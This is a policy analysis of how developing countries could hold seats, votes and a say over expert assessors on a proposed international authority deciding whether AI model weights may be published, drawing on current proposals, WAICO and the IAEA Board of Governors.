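# How developing countries could be represented on an international authority ruling on AI model releases

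## What the authority would decide and how it could be composed

Some governments, companies and researchers have proposed an international body to oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One power it could hold is to decide whether a company may publish a model for anyone to download. A body with that power, a release authority, would make rulings that affect every country, though very few countries have companies able to build such models. It is an open question how many seats and votes developing countries would have, and how much say over the experts who test the models. No release authority exists, so any account of how one would work is inferred from proposals and from institutions that do comparable jobs.

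### Open weights and the problem of recall

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A long and costly training process produces these numbers, which determine how the model responds to a user. A developer can keep the file on its own computers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its parameters, modify them and fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further on new data. The paper distinguishes this from "open source", which traditionally also requires publishing enough code, data and methods to rebuild the model from scratch. Many releases that companies advertise as open leave out much of that material. The difference matters little for a release authority, because the weights are what a person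 needs to repurpose a model.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, close an account or switch the model off. The developer loses that control once it publishes the model, because anyone can then copy the file and pass it on. Safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, can also be removed cheaply. Özcan and colleagues describe users who deliberately remove them by fine-tuning the model, and well-meaning users who weaken them by accident, often without standard tests detecting the change. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly worked with its models anyway.

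A wrong approval is therefore permanent, whereas the authority can reverse a wrong refusal the next year because the developer still has the file. Even so, the delay can do harm. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. At that pace, a model released a year late may find few users, and the people who would have used it will have gone a year without it. The difference between the two errors also holds only if nobody outside the authority's reach publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. It is a good reason to demand more evidence for an approval than for a refusal, but it does not justify refusing everything.

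### From application to appeal

Each developer now decides alone whether to release a model, within whatever national law applies. There is no common standard, and as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be, with expert evaluators setting the thresholds and governments enforcing them. An international authority applying this principle would probably need four steps.

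The process would begin with an application from the developer, perhaps through the government of the country where it is based. The application would include the developer's own test results and some form of access to the unpublished weights. That access would be more awkward to provide, because the weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

Technical assessors would then establish what the model can do. Since a determined misuser can remove the safeguards, the assessors would have to test the model with its refusals trained away. Özcan and colleagues write that future models could help people of average expertise do serious harm by creating novel pathogens or carrying out automated cyberattacks. A useful assessment would also compare the model with what is already public, because releasing a capability that anyone can already download adds little risk.

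A council of states would make the ruling. Assessors can report how much a model helps with some kind of attack, but governments with different interests will judge differently whether the model's benefits justify that risk. The council might approve the release, refuse it, or allow something narrower, such as access for vetted researchers. It also needs a default rule for when neither side has enough votes.

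Finally, the authority would need a procedure for appeal or review that accounts for the permanence of publication. A developer can contest a refusal at any time, but a state that thinks an approval mistaken achieves nothing if its appeal succeeds a week after the upload. The authority would therefore have to hold back publication for a fixed period after every approval, or only developers would have a right of appeal in practice. Each refusal would need a date on which the council reconsiders it, in case defences have improved or comparable models have appeared.

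### Seats, votes and experts

GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper on countries outside the AI frontier, treats a voice in governing AI and access to it as separate aims. On a release authority, voice involves three separate questions.

The authority's composition raises three questions. The first is who holds the seats. A treaty can reserve seats for states that meet a criterion, such as technological advancement, or have members elect states by region. It can also let a group of states, called a constituency, share one seat and choose who fills it. The second question is how votes count. Each seat may carry one vote, members may have different numbers of votes based on money or size (weighted voting), or a decision may need the required share of votes in each of two separate groups (a double majority). The third question, who appoints the experts, is easy to overlook. It may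 matter as much as the other two, because council members would vote on the experts' written assessments, and few would examine a model themselves.

A reform can give a country a vote but take away its say in who assesses the models. Suppose that Kenya has no seat on a council of 20, but African governments choose two of the ten expert assessors, one of whom is Kenyan. A reform enlarges the council to 25 and gives Kenya a seat with a full vote. In exchange, the secretariat takes over all expert appointments and recruits from the few national institutes that already test frontier models. Kenya now votes on every release, but nobody it helped choose contributes to the files it votes on.

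The recruitment rule in that example favours places where expertise is already concentrated, even though it looks neutral. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how universities, computing power and salaries draw researchers to a handful of countries, and how researchers from most of Africa, Asia and Latin America remain scarce at the leading AI conferences. It reports the same pattern in rule-making, where frameworks such as the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have gained influence without the involvement of most of the countries the paper discusses.

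Any answer to the three questions has to secure both legitimacy and technical competence. Legitimacy means that those bound by a body's decisions, including those who lose, accept its right to decide. Technical competence is the ability to judge evidence on a model's capabilities, safeguards and likely misuse. An approval needs no cooperation from governments and cannot be reversed once the developer uploads the weights, so the authority needs the competence to get it right the first time. A refusal holds only while every government with a capable developer on its territory enforces it, since one publisher anywhere can supply the whole world. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on legitimacy, above all among the governments that wanted the release. Competence helps there too, because a government that distrusts the assessment has little reason to accept the result.

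### What developing countries have at stake

Developing countries stand to gain more than most from an approval, but they may be less able to absorb the harm from a mistaken one. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, and Okolo and Raji cite a projection of a billion by 2027, far more than nearly any research institution in these countries can afford. Published weights let them avoid that expense. Hugging Face (2026), the main platform on which developers share models, notes that governments can fine-tune open models on local data under their own laws, and that running them on domestic hardware reduces reliance on foreign suppliers. Fine-tuning matters to speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and domestic hosting matters to any ministry that worries about a foreign company cutting off its service. The benefit is uneven, since Okolo and Raji report that only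 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and a country without data centres can do little with a very large model. But even countries without this infrastructure are exposed to the risks. A criminal group can download the weights in one country and attack a hospital or a bank in another, and a pathogen made with a model's help could spread to states that had no vote on the release. A health service with few laboratories, or a government with a small cybersecurity staff, would be less able to respond. A refusal spares these countries the added risk but leaves them dependent on whatever access frontier states and their companies choose to sell.

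### Who counts as a developing country

A treaty that reserves anything for developing countries has to define which states qualify, and several incompatible definitions are in use internationally. The United Nations acknowledged in its *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* that there is no agreed way to distinguish developed from developing countries.

UN bodies keep differing lists of developing countries. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, publishes a *Country classification* that sorts every economy as developed or developing, broadly by region. Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean are developing, as is Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The division follows an older usage, which the UN's statisticians maintain on the understanding that each state decides for itself which group it belongs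 to. The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) counts Israel as developing. UN DESA, the department that produces it, also has a third category, economies in transition, for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and others. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are developing on both lists, so a council could fill a developing-country quota with these three and technically comply under either.

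According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the bank sorts 218 economies every July into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups, using gross national income per person in the previous year. None of the four groups is called "developing", so a treaty would have to choose a cut-off. The measure is objective, but revised statistics can move a country up a group without making anyone better off. In 2026 Togo rose mainly because a census showed that it had 11.7% fewer people than earlier estimates, and Jordan rose because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. If eligibility for a seat depended on these groups, a country near the cut-off could lose its place because of such a revision.

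The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no definition of a developing country, so states declare themselves one, though other members can challenge a state that tries to use the provisions for developing countries. Those provisions, called "special and differential treatment", include longer deadlines and lighter commitments, so the status has economic value and governments fight over it. Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, complained that five of the six richest countries in the world were claiming it, according to The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics*. Self-declaration would be the simplest rule for a release authority to adopt and the easiest to abuse, since states would gain a seat or a veto by claiming the status.

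### China on both sides of the line

China is the hardest country to place on these lists, and one of the two that matter most to a release authority. It is a frontier state by any measure. Okolo and Raji put its share of AI patents at 69.7%, against 14.2% for the United States. It is also the main source of open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that users had built more than 100,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts China's share of downloads of popular new open models at 44.2% and the United States' share at 27.9%. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the gap then widened. Many applications to a release authority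 would therefore come from Chinese companies.

China calls itself a developing country, and both UN lists classify it as one. Its premier, Li Qiang, called it a "responsible major developing country" when he announced that it would claim no new privileges in trade talks, though it kept its developing-country status, according to Xinhua's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025). Lenk's *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* reads this as a way to soften Western criticism while staying among the developing states that regard China as an ally. Rising income will soon make the label harder to defend. Human Progress's *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* quotes an income of $14,230 per person, one per cent below the high-income threshold of $14,375. A Chinese government economist told Zhou and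 Ouyang, in *High-income status seen around corner* (2026), that the country would probably cross the threshold within one or two years, less time than most treaties take to negotiate.

The result of every formula depends on whether China is grouped with the developing countries or the frontier states. A hypothetical council might have 12 seats for developing countries and 6 for frontier states, with one vote per seat and decisions requiring two-thirds of each group. If China sits with the developing countries, the others have 11 seats, and China needs four allies to reach the five votes that block a decision. If it sits with the frontier states, the others have all 12 seats, but China needs only two allies, because three votes block a decision in the smaller group. Under voting weighted by economic size, including China would make the developing countries' total look large, but China would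 hold most of the increase. A quota for experts from developing countries has the same weakness, because qualified Chinese specialists could fill much of it without countries such as Kenya gaining anything.

China should be grouped with the states whose companies apply to release models, not with the developing countries, because the division that matters on this authority is between applicants' states and states that live with the outcome. The case for leaving China in the developing countries' group is that, for now, its companies want to publish models that many of those countries want, so they would vote together on a typical application. But Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warn that the Chinese government's support for open models may not continue, and a voting formula would outlast a change of policy.

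Writing this into a treaty would be hard, and China would not be the only country to resist. At a WTO meeting in September 2026, China's envoy rejected "objective criteria" for deciding which developing members qualify for special treatment. *中方世贸组织改革提案关于发展的建议获成员积极回应* (焦, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the African Group agreed that simple numerical indicators cannot measure development needs. A release authority that sorted its members by income or computing power could therefore lose legitimacy with the states it meant to favour. A treaty could avoid ruling on whether China is a developing country by giving it a seat by name and reserving the developing-country seats for others. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, already names China separately. It signs itself "the G77 and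 China" because China is not a formal member, as Inter Press Service's *US Legislators Strip China of Developing Nation Status* (2023) explains.

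## Existing AI proposals and the places they give developing countries

Groups of governments backed two plans for an international AI body in 2026, and neither would let the body decide whether a company may publish a model's weights. Finland and Norway led an appeal for states to consider creating an institution, but the appeal doesn't specify who would sit on it or how it would vote. China went further and founded an organisation by treaty. Most of the organisation's members are developing countries and each has a vote, but they have no authority over any model. Other proposals, made since 2023 by researchers, a company and a UN advisory body, focus much more on what an institution should do than on who should run it.

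### Designs from 2023 and 2024

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would set minimum standards for how governments supervise AI developers and check whether each government meets them. Other states would enforce the standards by refusing goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country, and they could also withhold specialised chips from that country. The proposal draws on the bodies that set standards for national regulators in aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' controls on money laundering.

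Under this design a national regulator would rule on each release of weights, and the international body would judge the regulator. The body would have some influence, because its standards could include conditions for publishing weights. But a country would lose its certificate only after a dangerous model was public. Trade sanctions also work better on goods that pass through customs than on a file that anyone can download. Many developing countries have no AI regulator and might have to create one just to keep their access to markets and chips.

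In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues described four separate institutions. A commission would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would spread access to advanced systems, and a joint research project would work on safety. The governance organisation comes closest to a release authority, though it would mainly set standards rather than rule on individual models.

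Separating access from safety makes sense for most policies but not for open weights, because publishing a model's weights spreads both access and risk. A treaty could give developing countries a strong voice in the access body and leave the safety body to frontier states. The safety body would then decide on open-weight releases, so developing countries would have the least say in the decisions that most affect access.

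In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body declined to recommend an international AI agency for the time being, although many people had suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The body's members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their governments or employers. They thought states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Meanwhile, they recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, and a fund and other help for countries short of AI capacity. The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue. Every member state can join the dialogue, which first met in July 2026, but it has no authority over developers.

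The advisory body also looked at which countries had taken part in seven international AI initiatives. These were the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 68 had joined at least one. The remaining 118, about three-fifths of the UN's members, had joined none.

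The sample behind those figures leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which its member states adopted in 2021. Signing a declaration also gives a country no vote on anything. The count is good evidence that most developing countries were absent while a small group wrote the early texts, but it does not measure their part in AI diplomacy as a whole.

Entry rules partly explain the absence of developing countries. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) sorted fifteen AI institutions and agreements by how they admit members. Four select members by shared values: the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe convention and the international network of AI safety institutes. The OECD principles select by capability. Three are regional, and three more, including the Bletchley and Seoul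 summits, restrict membership in other ways. Only four are open to any state: UNESCO's recommendation, the new UN dialogue and panel, a Chinese declaration of 2023, and WAICO, which was then still a Chinese proposal. None of the eight Western-led cases put the gap between rich and poor countries at the centre of its agenda.

Four of the paper's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored the documents without testing whether independent coders would agree. Their scores for "orientation" therefore deserve some caution, though anyone can check the entry rules. A larger gap for this report is that the coding gives an institution a point for having voting rules but does not record what those rules are. A state can be free to join an institution and still have very little power in it. The paper also dates from June 2026, a month before China's organisation had a treaty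 or any members.

### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal

The main proposal from governments outside China is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They devote one sentence to an institution, asking UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

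None of those powers would let the institution rule on a model's release. It could convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but the Call sets out no procedure for them to reach a decision, and it does not mention open weights. The institution would influence releases through standards. For example, it could specify which test results make a model too dangerous to publish, and governments could then write that into their own law.

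The Call has no provision on seats, votes or the appointment of experts. Because it addresses UN member states, universal membership may be intended, but an organisation can admit every country and still leave its decisions to a small board. The sentence about expertise in every region comes closest to a promise for developing countries, but it promises only access to evaluation. A country could receive that as a service without choosing any of the evaluators.

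Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 came from 20 countries, with two from Finland. Seven of the countries, about a third, are developing countries on UNCTAD's list: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. UN DESA's list leaves out Kazakhstan. Bahrain, Singapore and the Emirates are rich. No leader from Latin America or South Asia signed, and the only African signatories were from Kenya and South Africa.

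By mid-October the coalition had grown to more than 30 countries, most of them European, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. The states that matter most for enforcement did not join at the start. The day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Without the United States and China, the signatories could have almost no applicants to apply their standards to, however good those standards were.

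### A body of leading powers

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a governance body built around two states that could enforce a decision. The United States would lead it and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. Publishing the weights of a very capable model could count as a high-risk deployment, but coordination leaves each government free to make its own decision. The newspaper's account includes no seats or voting rule, and no place for any developing country except China, if China counts as one.

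Wide representation faces a serious challenge if two governments have authority over nearly every company that could apply. They can then enforce most refusals between them, and they have little obvious reason to share the decision with 190 others. But they may lose this advantage if capable developers appear in other countries, whose governments would then be asked to enforce refusals they had no part in making. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells access to its strongest models and Chinese companies compete with it by giving theirs away.

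In September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). In November his office named the plan the Manchester Compact and listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would set principles for governments to follow, but the announcement did not include a body that could rule on a model release.

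The G20 would at least include some developing countries. UNCTAD classes nine of its 19 member countries as developing, among them Brazil, India, Indonesia and China, and the African Union also has a seat. The group works by consensus, so each of them can hold up a text. But the African Union's single seat represents 55 states, and most small countries in Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean have no seat.

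### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, groups the 37 members at the end of July by region and places Russia in Asia.

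| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
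| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

UNCTAD classes 34 of these 37 countries as developing, including China. UN DESA classes 29 as developing, because it counts Georgia and the four Central Asian members as economies in transition. No Western country has joined, and India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, expects none to. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian Call, so at least some governments see no need to choose between them.

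Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that the members would be mostly developing countries, that the agreement would impose no political conditions on entry, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The first two predictions were correct. The third can be counted as correct too, since only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the public founding agreement article by article. The agreement creates a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session, and every member state counts towards the quorum. It elects its chair taking fair geographical spread into account. Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve its membership. Magliveras mentions no designated seats, regional quotas or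 weighted votes, so Lesotho would vote on equal terms with China.

The Council decides by consensus where it can. If all efforts at consensus fail, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories ratify, the quorum will be 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision if only 26 members turned up. (Magliveras calculates 13 votes for the original 29 members, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14 after rounding up.) At full attendance a decision needs 26 votes, so 13 members can block it. Africa has 13 of the 37 members that SESEC lists, so nothing could pass without them if they voted together, which is more power on paper than African governments have in most international bodies.

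The early months could look very different, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first country to ratify, in a decision by its legislature's standing committee on 6 November 2026. With three members, two would form a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote might then carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained. The more practical danger is that the first states to ratify can write the rules that the agreement leaves to the Council, including its procedure and the scale of contributions, before most of the African signatories join.

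How the organisation is funded may also matter. The Council will base members' contributions on the Universal Postal Union's classes, which include a special class for the least developed countries, and it can consider each member's ability to pay. These terms are generous to poor members, but the organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A body that ruled on releases would need a stricter rule, at least banning money from developers with applications before it.

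The organisation's functions, which cover only civilian AI, are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, and encourage an open-source ecosystem. None of these currently lets the Council approve or refuse a model. Magliveras thinks that the organisation could one day adopt binding principles without a further treaty. But prospective members have been publicly assured that joining will put no unnecessary limits on their AI development, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. That promise would be hard to reconcile with a power to forbid a model's publication.

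If its members ever gave it that power, its main weakness would be a lack of expertise. The agreement provides for no technical assessors, although the Council can create subsidiary bodies. SESEC observes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or simply adopt China's. China is the only member with companies at the frontier, so its specialists would be the obvious people to test the models, most of which would be Chinese. The other members could easily outvote China and still have to rely on Chinese evidence about the models. The organisation would have no power over American developers.

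### What governments asked for in September 2026

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, telling the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Jahangir and Hendrix collected similar demands that many developing countries made at the General Assembly in September. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, asked for an African stake in making the rules and linked the request to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo made the same link, mentioning cobalt. Minerals are one of the few things African governments can bargain with, since AI hardware depends on them.

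Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, most directly addressed the problem a release authority would face. He took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. A council on which Pakistan had a real vote might answer that objection, but an authority run by frontier states would confirm his fear even if it had sound reasons for refusing a model.

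Other governments were less sympathetic to restriction itself. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, rejected what he called paranoia about AI and contrasted its uses in health, farming and education with its use in war. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, objected to any government control over innovation. He promised to avoid regulating in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

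The differences between these positions would matter to anyone drafting a treaty. Nigeria complained about an approach that puts risk first, so more seats might win it over if the council also had to weigh the benefits of each release. India's claim is about sovereignty, and a foreign veto on an Indian model would conflict with that claim no matter how many developing countries had voted for the veto. Milei's argument rules out any release authority, whatever its membership. None of the three was speaking specifically about open weights, so how they would vote on a real application is guesswork, and a government might well change its mind just after a serious AI-assisted attack on its country.

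The disagreement also shows that a seat for "developing countries" may not represent a shared view. If Latin America and the Caribbean elected one member to a small council, Barbados and Argentina would both be eligible, although Mottley wants common rules and Milei wants none. Whichever country won would cast the region's vote. Giving each region two or three seats would ease the problem, as would requiring the elected member to report the views of the states that lost the election.

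### The case against a central body

Komaitis accepts most of the Finnish-Norwegian Call, including mandatory testing and independent evaluation, but doubts that the world needs a new central institution. He points to the internet, which grew worldwide without one. Separate bodies each do a narrow job. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out network addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a centre to coordinate the response, but it did not become a global authority. Teams formed around particular networks, sectors and countries, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them share what they learned.

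Komaitis argues that AI has the opposite structure. A few companies hold most of the computing power and expertise, and governments depend on those companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A global overseer would not end that dependence. Komaitis would build testing institutes in many countries and connect them through common methods, accreditation and controlled access to models, so that a laboratory in London could compare its results with those of one in Nairobi. A researcher in Nairobi might notice risks in a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. He cares more about preventing any single actor from controlling the knowledge than about giving everyone an equal seat.

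In some ways this is better for developing countries than a vote. It would place assessors in their own countries, whereas the Call and the agreement signed in Shanghai do not specify who would examine a model. It also requires no treaty, and a country could start with a small institute and a few specialists.

A network cannot issue a binding ruling, though, and releasing open weights requires one. Suppose institutes in London and Nairobi both test a model, and only the London institute finds it too dangerous to publish. They can compare methods and perhaps discover why they disagree. If they still disagree, the network has no way to decide which finding prevails, and the developer can publish in whichever country allows it. The comparison with internet security also fails for open weights. When a worm spreads, each team can repair its own network without waiting for the others, but no national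 institute can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

The way the internet is run supports this reply. Control is distributed where networks can do things differently. Domain names have to work the same way everywhere, since two organisations cannot both own the same address, so they rely on a single central list, which ICANN coordinates. A release of weights is similar, because the file is either available to the whole world or it is not. A central authority could still use Komaitis's network as a source of assessors. But it would have to decide which institutes to accredit, and a strict test of capacity could leave it with the same few laboratories in rich countries that it would have used anyway.

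## The IAEA Board of Governors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many proposals for AI take as their model, has reserved seats on its Board of Governors for technologically advanced countries since 1957. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All of its roughly 180 member states sit in a General Conference that meets once a year, but the 35-member Board makes most of the decisions. Thirteen countries hold Board seats because of their nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22. A release authority could use the same formula with AI in place of nuclear technology, although developing countries have tried to change the formula for most of the agency's history. The agency's statute does not define a developing country, so "developing" here follows UNCTAD's list.

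### How Article VI fills the seats

Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board first designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as uranium. It then designates the most advanced member in each of eight areas of the world that has none of the ten. This currently adds three countries, but the total number of designated seats could range from ten, if the ten leaders covered every area, to 17, if they all came from one. Designated members serve for a year, and the Board can designate them again without limit.

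The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. Twenty of these seats are reserved for particular areas. One of the remaining two is open to members from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other is open to members from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. Members in the 20 area seats cannot run for the same category again immediately after their term. Designated members do not face this restriction.

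IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), a set of reform proposals, gives the distribution of seats at that time and a draft list of the countries in each area. In the table, a seat open to three areas counts as a third of a seat for each.

| Area | Member states | Designated seats | Elected seats | Member states per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Latin America | 20 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
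| Western Europe | 23 | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 20 | 1 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Africa | 27 | 1 | 4⅓ | 5.1 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 18 | 1 | 2⅔ | 4.9 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 1 | 1⅔ | 3.0 |
| Far East | 7 | 2 | 1⅓ | 2.1 |

Africa had more members than any other region but the fewest seats per member. The formula still guarantees 14 of the 35 seats to Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia. Developing countries held more than half of the Board's seats in 2025–26, based on the membership listed in Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board*.

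### Votes and powers

Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. The Board is not divided into separate chambers, as the International Seabed Authority's council is. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast for or against. The budget, the appointment of the Director General and changes to the rules need two-thirds of those votes. A quorum is two-thirds of the governors.

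If all 35 members vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes and one requiring a two-thirds majority, such as the budget, needs 24. The 22 elected members can therefore outvote the 13 designated ones on most questions, but they need two more votes to pass a budget. Twelve votes can block a two-thirds decision, so either the designated members or the 14 members from the three mostly poorer areas can block one if they vote together.

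The Board considers applications for membership and approves both safety standards and the agreements under which the agency inspects a country's nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*. Its closest equivalent to ruling on a model release is finding that a country has broken one of these agreements. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can find a breach by a simple majority. If it does, it tells the country to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

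As at the IAEA, specialists at a release authority would establish the facts and governments would judge them. But the Board rules on something a country has already done, and inspectors can return the following year, whereas a release authority would permit something that nobody could undo. The Board's majority rule would be too weak for that, because with 24 governors present and ten abstaining, eight votes would be enough to pass a decision. Approving the release of open weights should require at least a majority of the whole council.

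The Director General, not the Board, appoints the agency's staff, including its inspectors, and the statute puts competence first and wide geographical recruitment second. A seat on the Board therefore gives a developing country a say over who leads the agency, but very little over who examines the evidence. A member country without a seat can still put an item on the Board's agenda, and the Board can invite that country to attend. This right is useful, and a release authority could easily copy it.

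### The first Board

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) reconstructs the negotiations over Board seats from the agency's archives. The United States circulated a draft statute in 1955 with 16 seats, ten of them for countries that contributed nuclear material or technical help. Twelve countries, including India, then negotiated the text. In March 1956 India's delegate warned that a few industrially advanced countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. Belgium, a large producer of source material, argued that the agency could not exist without the producers and owed them seats.

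The resulting Board had 23 members, more than half of them designated.

| How they got their seats in 1957 | Members |
|---|---|
| Five most advanced | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in an area without one of the five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Producers of source materials, and one supplier of technical assistance | Czechoslovakia, Portugal, Sweden |
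| Elected | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

India, which had warned against domination by the advanced countries, now had a designated seat, and it still held one after the enlargements of 1963 and 1973. The rule about uncovered areas helped the strongest developing country in each area but not its neighbours.

The neighbours depended on elected seats, three of which were not assigned to any area. According to South Africa's delegate, the negotiators had agreed informally that two of these "floating" seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. The agreement was unwritten, and not every government felt committed to it. In 1956, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria had proposed amending the statute to guarantee Africa and the Middle East two elected seats, but the amendment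 failed. At the first election Guatemala, Peru and Turkey won the floating seats, and Morocco, the second candidate from Africa and the Middle East, lost.

In 1961 the General Conference agreed to add two elected seats and to guarantee three seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East together. At the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate. Britain then proposed that two African countries take part in the Board's work without a vote. Some governments called this second-class membership, but none voted against it. Ghana and Tunisia took up their non-voting places in 1962, after another election in which no African country won a seat. The new seats became available in 1963, and Morocco and Congo were among the first to fill them.

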